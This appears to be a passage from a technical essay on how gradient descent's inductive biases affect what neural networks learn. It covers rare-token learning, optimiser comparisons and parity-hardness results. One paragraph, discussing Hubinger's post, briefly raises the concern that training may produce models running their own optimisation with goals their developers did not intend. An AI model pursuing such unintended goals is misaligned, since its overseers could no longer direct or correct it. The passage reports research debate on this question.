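This can be solved exactly. The difference between 1/q and 1/p shrinks as e^(−pt), so learning the outcome takes a time of order 1/p.

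Suppose a token in a vocabulary of 50,000 occurs once in a million tokens, and the model starts by giving it a probability of 1/50,000. This is 20 times too high, and after 640,000 steps of size 1 the probability is still twice what it should be. A token that occurs once in 50 has a time constant of 50 steps. If the table has a separate row for each context, the gradient for a row also shrinks in proportion to the frequency of its context. An outcome with probability p, in a context that makes up a share c of the data, takes time of order 1/(cp) to learn.

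This single error barely changes the loss, since doubling a probability of one in a million adds only about 0.0000003 nats. But text contains many rare tokens. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyzes how this affects a table trained with squared error to predict each token from the one before. The eigenvalues in this problem are exactly the frequencies of the preceding tokens.

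If frequencies fall as 1/k^α with α above 1, Kunstner and Bach's result matches the power law derived above, with a = b = α. At α = 1 (Zipf's law), that power law's exponent would be zero. Each tenfold range of ranks then contributes about equally to the loss, and the number of steps needed to cut the excess loss to a share ε of its starting value grows as d^(1−ε), where d is the vocabulary size. For 50,000 tokens, ignoring constants, halving the excess takes about 220 steps, while cutting it to 10 per cent takes about 17,000. Gradient descent on web text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens came close to this prediction. They used exact gradients, so the slowness didn't come from sampling noise.

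In a language model, a shared network computes the logits, so what it learns about common tokens can help it predict rare ones. Even so, *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) proves an upper bound on the size of a rare token's gradient in the output layer. The bound gets smaller as the token gets rarer and as the model gives it less probability.

### Simple statistics first

Components with large eigenvalues tend to be smooth functions of the input, and those with small eigenvalues tend to vary rapidly. Gradient descent therefore usually fits the broad shape of a target before its fine detail, a tendency researchers call spectral bias. Unlimited data don't remove this bias. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) describes Wang and Pehlevan's analysis of linear diffusion models, in which they assumed an infinite dataset and found that the models first learn the directions in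 which the data vary most.

A related tendency, called distributional simplicity bias, is to learn simple statistics of the data before complex ones. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first use differences between the class averages, then the way pairs of input values vary together, and only later more complicated relationships. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026), a diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Its loss on the photographs became lower than its loss on Gaussian images with the same pairwise statistics only after about 1,000 steps, when it started to use relationships among more than two pixels.

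In text, the simplest statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that these frequencies play the same role as averages and correlations in images, and that language models learn the short sequences first. *Position* cites a study that found that, early in training, a small part of a language model is dedicated to predicting each token from the previous one. A model stopped at that point would have roughly the right frequencies for short sequences but the wrong long-range structure, even if none of its training text had been repeated.

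It is less clear that simplicity is the cause. *Position* raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in natural data. The softmax table is consistent with this, because it learns common outcomes much sooner than rare ones even though no outcome is simpler than any other.

Changing how often examples appear in the training data also changes how quickly a model learns their features. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) uses a brief training run of a small model to find examples that the small model learns late, then includes more of them in the main model's training data. The main model then learns easy and difficult features at more similar speeds. But with unlimited training, it would converge to the altered distribution rather than the original one.

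### The Deep Bootstrap experiments

If inductive bias mostly acts through speed, then a network that generalises well from a small dataset should also be one that learns quickly from unlimited data. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, tested this by training each network twice, with the same optimiser, step sizes and number of steps. In what they call the Real World, the network passes repeatedly over a fixed dataset. In the Ideal World, every step uses fresh examples, so training follows the population loss. They then write

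Real World test error = Ideal World test error + bootstrap error

and ask how large the last term is.

The experiment needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so Nakkiran and colleagues generated 6 million similar ones with a diffusion model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5 per cent accurate. Real World networks made 100 passes over 50,000 images, while Ideal World networks trained on 5 million images once each. A full run of either kind took about 39,000 steps, with 128 images per step. The researchers stopped both runs early if the Real World training error fell below 1 per cent, because after that the Real World network hardly changes while the Ideal World network can keep improving.

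Nakkiran and colleagues measured soft error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At the end of training, the Real World and Ideal World soft errors on new images were close for a wide range of standard designs, although the Ideal World networks had trained on 100 times as many different images. The two errors were also often within 3 per cent of each other for 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with between 70,000 and 5.5 million parameters. A task with real photographs, telling hunting dogs from birds, gave further support. The Real World networks made 120 passes over 10,000 images, while the Ideal World networks used 155,000 images fewer than eight times each, with random cropping and flipping, to approximate unlimited data.

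The experiment most relevant to inductive bias compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it responds to an object in much the same way wherever the object appears. The fully connected network could represent every function that the convolutional one could, and it had 1.17 billion parameters, compared with 6.6 million for the convolutional network. Both fitted the 50,000 training images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on new images.

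The convolutional network had the same advantage in the Ideal World, where no image repeats and there is no fixed training set to fit. Its error on the population fell much faster than the fully connected network's, and each network's test error was nearly identical in the two worlds. The traditional explanation, that gradient descent finds a better function in the convolutional network among all those that fit the training set, doesn't apply in the Ideal World. Greater capacity didn't help the fully connected network in the time available. If premise 4 holds for both networks, the fully connected network would eventually do at least as well, but the experiment doesn't show how long that would take.

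Pretraining had a similar effect. Networks first trained on other images generalised better from a small dataset and learned faster from fresh data. Enlarging the Real World dataset helped mainly because the network took longer to fit it, so its performance stayed close to that of the Ideal World network for longer.

### What a small bootstrap error leaves open

Nakkiran and colleagues found larger gaps when they used small datasets and when they didn't randomly alter the images. They also give an example with a large gap, in which a linear model has to learn a linear rule with 1,000 inputs from 20 examples. The 20 examples don't contain enough information to determine the rule, but the model can find it with fresh data. The gap was small when they instead used 100 examples and a rule that no linear model can represent.

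Their choice of soft error as the measure matters even more for the claim about the limit. When the label is "yes" with probability 0.7 for every input, as in the earlier example, a model that outputs 0.7 has a soft error of 0.42. A model that copies the nearest neighbour's label with complete confidence has the same soft error but an infinite log loss. A model that always answers "yes" with complete confidence has a soft error of 0.30. The true distribution therefore doesn't minimise soft error, and two networks with equal soft errors can be at very different distances from it. Nakkiran and colleagues report that log loss diverged drastically between the two worlds because the Real World networks became overconfident.

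Kernel theory explains why the errors stay close for a while. Early in training, the network learns the components with the largest eigenvalues, and even a modest dataset is enough to estimate those accurately. Repeated and fresh examples therefore have nearly the same effect until training reaches components that the dataset is too small to determine. Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods*, proved that there is a stage in which the test errors stay close although the training error on the finite dataset is already much lower. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) gives a similar explanation for kernel methods in general, and its predicted curves closely resembled those of real networks. Ghosh and colleagues also constructed an example showing that faster training isn't necessary for better generalisation, although the two go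 together in the networks that people use.

For language models, the two worlds agree for fewer passes. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that a few passes over the same text lower the loss nearly as much as an equal amount of fresh text, after which the benefit drops sharply. Kim and colleagues found that too many passes raised the loss unless they used strong weight decay. These studies measured log loss, the same measure on which the two worlds diverged for image networks. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling* found, however, that when fine-tuning models on long worked solutions, several passes over a small set could produce better results than the same number of steps on a larger one. Fine-tuning is a short final stage of training, so this doesn't contradict the evidence from pretraining, but it shows that fresh data aren't always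 better at a fixed number of steps.

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested another supposed source of bias, the noise from using few examples per step. Small batches often improve generalisation on a finite dataset, but Vyas and colleagues found no such advantage in training runs that used each image or piece of text only once. Small batches only reduced the computation per step, and the networks appeared to follow the path of noiseless gradient descent with some random variation around it.

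### Whether the bias washes out with scale

People commonly believe either that inductive bias matters less as data and models grow or that it remains important at every scale.

The case for treating inductive bias as speed of learning often starts from Bayesian inference, where the data eventually outweigh any prior that gives the truth some probability. How soon this happens depends on how much the competing hypotheses differ. Suppose a prior gives some wrong distribution 2^1000 times the probability of the true one. If the wrong distribution has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the truth, about 69,000 observations cancel that advantage. If the divergence is a millionth of a nat, it takes about 690 million. So even in Bayesian inference, the bias disappears quickly only for large errors.

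evhub (2019), in *Inductive biases stick around*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, argues that the Bayesian result is misleading for neural networks. His evidence is double descent. As a network grows while the dataset stays fixed, its test error can fall, rise around the size at which the network can just fit every training example, and then fall again. Beyond that size, all the networks fit the training data perfectly, so further improvement can't come from a better fit. Hubinger attributes it to inductive bias and concludes that larger networks can be simpler in some sense than smaller ones. He cares about this because he expects simplicity to favour models that carry out an optimisation process of their own, which could have goals that their developers didn't intend.

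The replies dispute both the evidence and the conclusion. The commenter samsamoa points out that double descent disappears when training stops as soon as performance on held-out data stops improving. Rohin Shah replies that adding data to a fixed model should reduce the influence of inductive bias, while enlarging the model on fixed data should increase it. He also expects powerful AI systems to have far fewer parameters than they would need to fit all their training data, in which case Hubinger's argument from perfect fits wouldn't apply to them.

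Shah's distinction amounts to whether data or capacity goes to infinity first. Double descent concerns taking capacity to infinity first, but the limit claim depends on taking data to infinity first, so Hubinger's main evidence doesn't count against the limit claim. Hubinger also mentions, however, that inductive bias matters a lot when training takes few steps. That is true even with unlimited data, and the eigenvalues show how many steps count as few.

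Another commenter, John_Maxwell, objects that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. The evidence for spectral bias supports a preference for smooth functions, so it doesn't show that gradient descent favours compact algorithms. Parity functions are an extreme example of the difference, because they are easy to describe but their output flips whenever a single relevant bit flips.

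Experiments on architectures support both positions. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) trained fully connected networks on images and found that scale can compensate for their lack of built-in visual structure, although the best use of a given amount of computation shifts towards more training examples. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared vision models with activity in the brains of primates. Networks with strong built-in structure matched the brain better when data were limited, but the differences shrank as the training set grew. (This measures similarity to a brain, which is only indirectly related to the population loss.)

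In contrast, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of a good bias grows with computation. They trained networks to predict the forces between atoms. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on it in the same way, and equivariant architectures have this rule built in. As computation increased, the losses of equivariant networks fell with a better exponent than those of unconstrained networks. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that developers shouldn't leave a model to discover such symmetries from data.

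Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Suppose one architecture's excess loss falls as t^(−0.3) and another's as t^(−0.2).

| Excess loss | Steps at t^(−0.3) | Steps at t^(−0.2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,200 | 100,000 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 million | 10 billion | 2,200 |

Both losses tend to zero, so the difference between them disappears, and so does the bias's effect on the loss. But the slower architecture needs more training steps to reach the same loss, by a factor that grows without limit, so the bias has a larger effect on the number of steps needed at larger scales. If only the coefficients differed, this factor would stay constant. With an exponent of 0.2, for example, doubling the coefficient always means 32 times as many steps.

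The limit claim requires only that the effect of the inductive bias disappear in the limit of infinite data. Premise 5 depends on the ratio, and the evidence that a good bias keeps its advantage as data grows is stronger where the structure of the problem is known exactly, as with the symmetries of physics. Nobody has an equally precise description of the structure of text.

### Optimisers that equalise the speeds

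The components discussed so far are learned slowly because gradient descent moves along each direction in proportion to its gradient, but a different optimiser can change this. In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) start with a linear model that has one input with variance 1 and another with variance ε. Each step of ordinary gradient descent, with step size η, multiplies the error along the weak input by 1 − ηε. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, reducing that error to about a third takes around 100,000 steps. If the optimiser first divides the gradient along each input by that input's variance, the factor becomes 1 − η for both, and ten steps are enough. Their general method rescales the gradient of each layer so that all its main directions progress at the same speed. On several arithmetic problems, it removed long plateaus in test accuracy.

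Muon, an optimiser popular for language models, does something similar. It splits the update for each weight matrix into independent directions and makes the update the same size in every direction. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version on a two-layer linear network. Gradient descent learns a feature of strength s in time proportional to 1/s, so it learns the strongest features first. The simplified Muon learns all features at the same speed and finishes the weakest first, in time proportional to √s. A feature with a hundredth of the strength takes 100 times as long to learn under gradient descent, but a tenth as long under the simplified Muon.

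This speed can come with worse performance on inputs that training never covers. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network that connected seven kinds of input to seven kinds of output through a shared layer. The same rule applied to all 49 combinations, but the training data contained only 14. With SGD, the network learned the shared rule and was also correct on the missing combinations. With the simplified Muon, it learned the 14 combinations separately and failed on the others. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly, so more data from the same 14 combinations would give no reason to prefer either. Here, the order of learning affected the final model even though the loss reached its minimum.

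The slower optimiser isn't always better in this respect. Another experiment added one pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position indicated the correct label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit for longer and did better than Muon on pictures without the pixel. When it was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

Noise can partly restore the order of learning. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, point out that Muon's equal speeds depend on exact gradients. In their simplified model, the optimiser keeps only the sign of each direction's gradient. If two directions have gradients of 0.1 and 0.01, then without noise both have sign +1 and move equally fast. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the sign is often wrong, and the average moves are 0.080 and 0.008, again in proportion to the gradients. The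 model then learns strong features before weak ones. Their theory assumes noise of equal size in every direction, but in experiments with vision and language models, smaller batches also led to simpler internal representations. This is consistent with the results of Vyas and colleagues on SGD, because noise doesn't change the average SGD step.

Equalising speeds is especially useful for rare tokens. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) finds that Muon learns rare classes more evenly than Adam. Kunstner and Bach also analysed sign descent, a simplified model of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount. When token frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of steps sign descent needs grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, while the number gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size. They estimate that sign descent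 is about 100 times faster for common vocabulary sizes. When frequencies fall off more steeply than in Zipf's law, sign descent scales worse than gradient descent.

Their analysis uses exact gradients. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that with small batches, these methods can change what the model converges to as well as how fast it converges. If a token appears in one batch out of ten, one update raises its logit for every nine that lower it. SGD makes the increase much larger than each decrease, and they balance when the model's probability equals the true one. Sign descent makes all ten updates the same size, so the logit keeps falling however low the probability already is.

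RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, lies between the two. It divides each gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. This average is largest just after the token appears, so it shrinks the upward push most. Let κ be the number of steps between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the average extends. For a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar proves that when the intervals are long, the model's probability settles at a fixed share of the true one:

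q/p = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

| κ | Model's probability as a share of the true one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.034 |

The learning rate doesn't appear in the formula, so smaller steps don't help, but SGD doesn't have this bias. When the average covers 20 steps and each batch has 4,096 tokens, κ is about 10 for a token that makes up 1.2 millionths of the text. Real tokens appear at random intervals, which makes the shortfall even larger in Kar's simulations when κ is high.

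Kar derived the formula for a model that ignores context, and tested the effect in a small language model whose training data came from a known distribution. The optimisers with the bias also fitted that distribution less well. This work is a single preprint with small experiments. Larger batches reduce the bias because each token then appears more often. A batch ten times as large would bring κ down to about 1 for the same token. Lengthening the running average during training also reduces the bias, much as SGD needs shrinking steps to settle at the minimum. But if the batch size and the length of the average stay fixed, unlimited data won't bring such a model to the true distribution, even when the loss is convex and the model can represent the distribution exactly.

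## Targets a network can represent but cannot learn in feasible time

An optimiser can speed up the learning of a slow component only if the gradient contains a usable signal about it. For some targets this signal is too weak to detect with any feasible amount of computation, even though a small network can represent the target exactly. If the true distribution contains such a target, premise 5 fails. The standard example is a parity function.

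### A hidden set of bits

Suppose that each input consists of n random bits, and that the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some fixed but unknown set S are 1. A network with one hidden layer can compute the label once S is known. For three relevant bits, let s be the number of them that are 1. Then

max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, as required. In general, k relevant bits need only k ReLU neurons. The input determines the label, so the entropy is zero, compared with a loss of 0.693 nats for guessing.

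The data also contain enough information to identify S. Each example gives a linear equation about which bits belong to S, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With n = 50, sixty random examples determine S about 99.9 per cent of the time, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, then finds it in a fraction of a second.

### How little the gradient depends on the target

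If we write the bits as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, the parity is the product of the relevant bits. When we multiply the parities of two different sets, the bits in both sets cancel, leaving the product of the bits in only one. This product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its average is zero, and the two parities are called orthogonal. A model that computes the parity of only 24 of the 25 relevant bits is therefore right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. Gradient descent relies on nearly correct models having a lower loss than bad ones, which is true in most learning problems but not for parity.

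Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned orthogonality into a bound on the gradient. Let f(x) be the model's output, h(x) the parity, and g(x) the list of derivatives of f(x) with respect to the weights. For squared loss (with a factor of ½), the population gradient is

E[f(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)]

Only the second term depends on the target. For a single weight j, it is the correlation between h and gⱼ. We can treat functions as vectors whose inner product is the average of their product. The 2ⁿ possible parities are then perpendicular vectors of length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of their correlations with gⱼ add up to at most E[gⱼ²]. The average over the 2ⁿ targets is at most E[gⱼ²]/2ⁿ. Adding up all the weights gives

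variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2ⁿ

where G² is the expected squared length of g(x).

For n = 50 the bound is about 10⁻¹⁵ G². The part of the gradient that depends on S therefore has a typical size of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ G, which is below the relative rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. Sampling noise is a bigger problem, because if the gradient on one example varies by about G, detecting the dependence on S at a single step takes around 10¹⁵ examples.

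The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights, and it covers log loss with two outcomes. Enlarging the network can increase G², but G² would have to grow by a factor of 2⁵⁰ to offset the factor of 2⁵⁰ in the bound. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with 10n hidden neurons, more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing.

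The difficulty comes from not knowing which bits the set S contains. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable LSTM can learn the parity of all the bits, which is a single known target.

### Statistical queries

A bound on the gradient at one point doesn't rule out learning over many steps, but Michael Kearns proved a result that does, for a large class of methods, in a 1998 paper on statistical queries. In his model, the learner chooses a function of x and y with values between −1 and 1 and receives the function's average over the true distribution, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Each entry of a suitably scaled population gradient is an average of this kind.

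For parity, every such average is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on S and a correlation with the parity of S. By the same use of Pythagoras' theorem, at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ. Whoever answers the queries could therefore leave out the correlation every time, and each answer would rule out at most 1/τ² candidate sets. With τ = 0.001, ruling out all but one set would take at least about a billion queries for n = 50 and about 10²⁴ for n = 100. Kearns proved that no method can learn parities from polynomially many queries with a polynomially small tolerance.

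The tolerance is essential, because exact gradients would reveal even a difference of 10⁻³⁰. SGD also has access to single examples as well as averages. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) constructs a network whose initial weights make SGD, with one example per step, imitate any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Such a network can learn parities by imitating Gaussian elimination. Its initial weights don't depend on the target, and the construction tolerates a small amount of noise. But the result fails for gradients averaged over the whole distribution with similar noise, because averaging removes the information about individual examples.

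*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that what SGD can learn depends on batch size and gradient precision. Let b be the number of examples per step and ρ the precision of the gradients, which lie between −1 and 1. If bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitable model can imitate any method that learns from samples. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can learn only what statistical-query methods can. With ρ = 0.001 and n = 50, the first condition covers batches of up to 124 examples, and the second covers batches much larger than 4 million. It is unknown what SGD can learn with batch sizes between these two ranges.

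These constructions rule out a general proof that SGD can't learn parity, but they aren't evidence that ordinary networks can learn it. They rely on initialising the network to simulate Gaussian elimination, which nobody does in practice. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training a randomly initialised network will fail if the target's average squared correlation with such networks is smaller than any inverse polynomial in the input size.

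### Ordinary SGD without added noise

Many hardness results for SGD assume convenient or even adversarial noise in the gradients, which behaves differently from real sampling noise. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) therefore analyses SGD directly, with one fresh example per step and standard random initial weights.

One of their targets is sin(u·x), where x has d independent Gaussian coordinates and u is an unknown vector of length √d. Like parity, it oscillates rapidly along one hidden direction. They prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained with a small step size, makes almost no progress for exp(d^(1/3)) steps. With high probability, the loss during those steps differs from its starting value by at most an exponentially small multiple of the size of the neurons' outputs. The result holds even if each neuron computes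 a sine, as the target does.

The gradient is exponentially small unless some neuron's weight vector points roughly along u. Until one does, sampling noise dominates, and each weight vector moves almost like a random walk. A random direction in d dimensions has a cosine of about 1/√d with u, or 0.03 when d = 1,000. The proof shows that the dependence between successive steps has little effect on this alignment, so the weights stay unaligned with u.

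The guarantee is weak for moderate dimensions. It rules out success within about 22,000 steps when d = 1,000, but within about 10⁴³ when d is a million. It also holds only above some unspecified dimension, and the proof uses the correlation loss, −y·f(x), which is simpler than log loss. Barzilai and Shamir prove a lower bound of roughly d^(p−1) steps for a product of p bounded, smooth functions with mean zero, each depending on a different hidden direction. The bound also covers deep networks whose gradients remain well behaved. They also list problems for which statistical-query bounds overstate the difficulty for SGD, such as finding a hidden pattern in a noisy tensor (a table with three or more indices).

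### Sparse parity and hidden progress

Parity becomes learnable when only a few bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of n = 10, 20 or 30, using fresh examples at every step. For each main combination of settings, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), meaning n to a power proportional to k. This is close to the statistical-query lower bound of order n^k, but the exponent increased for larger n.

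The loss typically stayed near the level of guessing for most of the run, then fell abruptly. Two results suggest that SGD was not simply searching at random for the right set before the drop. Random search sometimes succeeds very early, but none of the million runs that Barak and colleagues timed did. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights, and the choice of examples had little effect.

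They traced the progress to small differences in the gradient. For a single ReLU neuron with all weights equal to 1 and the correlation loss, the gradient for weight i is, up to sign, the average of (parity of S) × xᵢ over inputs with at least as many +1s as −1s. If i belongs to S, the two factors of xᵢ cancel and leave a parity of k − 1 bits. If i doesn't, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. The smaller parity is more strongly correlated with whether +1s are in the majority, so the relevant weights have larger gradients. The table gives the gradient sizes for n = 51 and the number of examples needed, estimated as one over the square of the difference between the two sizes.

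| Relevant bits | Gradient, relevant weight | Gradient, other weight | Examples needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | about 300 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | about 900,000 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | about 200 million |

Barak and colleagues prove that SGD can use this difference to train a ReLU network if the initialisation is special and each batch has on the order of n^k examples. Their experiments succeeded with much smaller batches, which the proof doesn't cover.

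A simpler network shows how steady progress can produce a plateau. Suppose 300 inputs form three groups of 100, each with one relevant bit, and the output is the product of three weighted sums, one for each group. All the weights start at 1. Under gradient flow on the correlation loss, only the three relevant weights change. Each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, so dw/dt = w² and w = 1/(1 − t).

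| Time t | Relevant weight | Share of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled, but the other 99 bits in each group still outweigh them. The error rate starts to fall quickly only when a relevant weight is comparable to the typical sum of the others, about 10. As with the plateaus of the two-layer linear network, a flat curve doesn't show whether more progress is coming.

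### Exchanging width for examples

In experiments by Barak and colleagues, adding capacity by widening the network reduced the number of steps needed to find the relevant bits, but only up to a certain width. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) gives a theory of what width can achieve in a network with one hidden layer, when the learner receives each first-layer gradient to within an error τ. If every reported gradient is zero, the learner can't change that layer.

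Their measure of width counts how many different features the hidden layer provides, so duplicate neurons don't add to it. Once S is known, a width proportional to k is enough to represent the parity. Discovering S takes an effective width R of about n^(k−1)·τ², ignoring logarithms and factors that depend only on k. (The matching upper and lower bounds disregard the signs of the weights.) Averaging N fresh examples makes τ² about 1/N, so the condition becomes

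N × R ≈ n^(k−1)

With n = 100 and k = 4, the right-hand side is a million. Under this rule, a layer with 1,000 distinct features would need about 1,000 examples, and a layer with 10 would need about 100,000.

A wider network can learn from fewer examples if each neuron reads fewer inputs. A neuron that reads only s of the n inputs gives a stronger signal if those s include the bits it needs, but it takes about (n/s)^(k−1) neurons, times a logarithm, to make sure that some neuron reads those bits. With k = 4, reducing s from 100 to 10 cuts the number of examples by a factor of 1,000 but multiplies the number of neurons by at least as much, so the product of the two doesn't shrink. Singh and colleagues report experiments that support the predicted dependence on n, although real training departs from the idealised trade-off.

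### A landscape without bad minima

Parity might seem hard because gradient descent gets stuck in a local minimum. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, show that it can be hard without any such trap. They study tree tensor networks, which resemble logic circuits with adjustable gates. The network represents the bit 0 as the vector (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1). A gate with two inputs u and v has eight weights, and entry c of its output is

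Σ uₐ v_b W_abc

where the sum runs over the values 0 and 1 of a and b. Setting W_abc to 1 when c is the parity of a and b, and to 0 otherwise, gives a gate that computes the parity of two bits. Connecting n − 1 of these gates in a tree gives the parity of n bits. For 64 bits, that takes 63 gates and 504 weights.

The gates pass vectors of length 2 to each other (a bond dimension of 2). Such trees can represent the parity of any subset of the inputs, so Kearns's theorem applies to them. Gradient descent therefore cannot learn some of the functions these trees can represent in polynomially many steps at the limited precision the theorem assumes.

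Yet Furman and colleagues prove that every local minimum of the population loss that is also a minimum-norm point is a global minimum. A point is minimum-norm if no other setting of the weights computes the same function with a smaller sum of squares. Gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm point passes only through such points, which makes the condition less restrictive. Without the condition, the theorem guarantees only that from any setting that isn't optimal, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. The theorem assumes squared loss and a target that the tree can represent exactly. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and give counterexamples for cases where the theorem's assumptions fail.

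Bad minima therefore can't be the whole explanation, and they propose very flat saddle points instead. They prove that any point with zero gradient that isn't a global minimum is rank-deficient, meaning that a gate doesn't make full use of one of its connections. For the parity of all n bits, they examine the point where every weight is ½. Each gate then outputs (½, ½) for any pair of bits, so the network as a whole gives even odds. (They call this state "halfway" learned, though its predictions are no better than guesses.)

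To improve from there, the output has to become correlated with the parity. A gate that still ignores its inputs passes on no information about them, so the correlation is a product of small changes, with a factor from every gate. Furman and colleagues prove that the saddle has order at least n/2. Within a small distance r of it, the loss can fall by at most

C·r^(n/2 + 1)

for some constant C. With 64 inputs the exponent is 33.

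Such flatness slows training. Suppose the loss falls by exactly r^m/m at distance r from the saddle along the way down. Gradient flow then moves away from the saddle at the rate r^(m−1). Starting at r = 0.1, it reaches r = 1 after 2.3 units of time if m = 2, but after about 3 × 10²⁹ units if m = 33. Existing guarantees that gradient descent escapes saddle points in polynomial time require a direction in which the loss curves downwards, as it does when m = 2.

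The argument has a gap because the saddle belongs to the parity of all n bits, which is one known target, while Kearns's theorem concerns the parity of an unknown set of bits. Furman and colleagues also don't prove that training from typical starting weights passes close to the saddle. They present flat saddles as a possible mechanism and conjecture that other hard targets have them too. But the two theorems together are enough to show that premises 4 and 5 are distinct, because gradient descent can need an infeasible number of steps even when the loss has no bad minima of the relevant kind.

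### Why real targets may be easier

The results on parity assume independent, evenly balanced bits, and bits in real data are neither. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 0.75, so its mean is 0.5. A relevant bit's correlation with the parity of k bits is then 0.5^(k−1), and an irrelevant bit's is 0.5^(k+1). With k = 10, these are about 0.002 and 0.0005. A few hundred thousand examples are enough to detect the difference, and the number needed hardly depends on n, the total number of bits. With balanced bits, both correlations would be zero.

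Targets can also contain simpler parts that lead to the harder ones. Compare the parity x₁x₂x₃ with the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

which has what researchers call a staircase structure. In the sum, x₁ alone is correlated with the target. Once a learner has found x₁, it can look for a bit whose product with x₁ is correlated with the target, and then extend that product by another bit. With n = 1,000, this search involves at most about 3,000 candidates, while there are about 166 million sets of three bits. Furman and colleagues cite work by Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adsera and others that relates the course of gradient-based training to the size of the largest leap, meaning how many new bits the learner has to find at once. They also cite a study by Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz of Boolean circuits, in which the condition for learning concerns correlations at the intermediate gates.

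Data that include intermediate results can also make these targets feasible to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with groups of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the k slopes. Networks trained only on this label learned slowly, and for larger k they made no visible progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that were also trained on the slope of each image did much better after only 2,500 steps. Similarly, when a text includes the running parity after each bit, the network can do a series of small searches instead of one search over 2ⁿ sets of bits.

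Much of language plausibly has this structure. Frequent letter patterns help a model recognise words, and words help it recognise phrases, so each improvement makes the next one easier to find. This would explain why language models learn so much despite the worst-case theorems, but nobody has shown that a model can learn every regularity in text through such small steps. Barak and colleagues leave open the extent to which language and programming tasks contain searches like the one for a hidden parity.

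### Cryptography and missing working

Some regularities are almost certainly infeasible for gradient descent to learn, because people designed them to be unlearnable. Suppose a dataset consists of random 128-bit messages, each followed by its encryption under one fixed, secret key. The message and the key determine the encrypted text, so its entropy given the message is zero, and a network of moderate size with the key in its weights could predict it perfectly. A model without the key has a loss of about 89 nats on each encrypted message. Any method that did noticeably better after a feasible amount of training would break the cipher.

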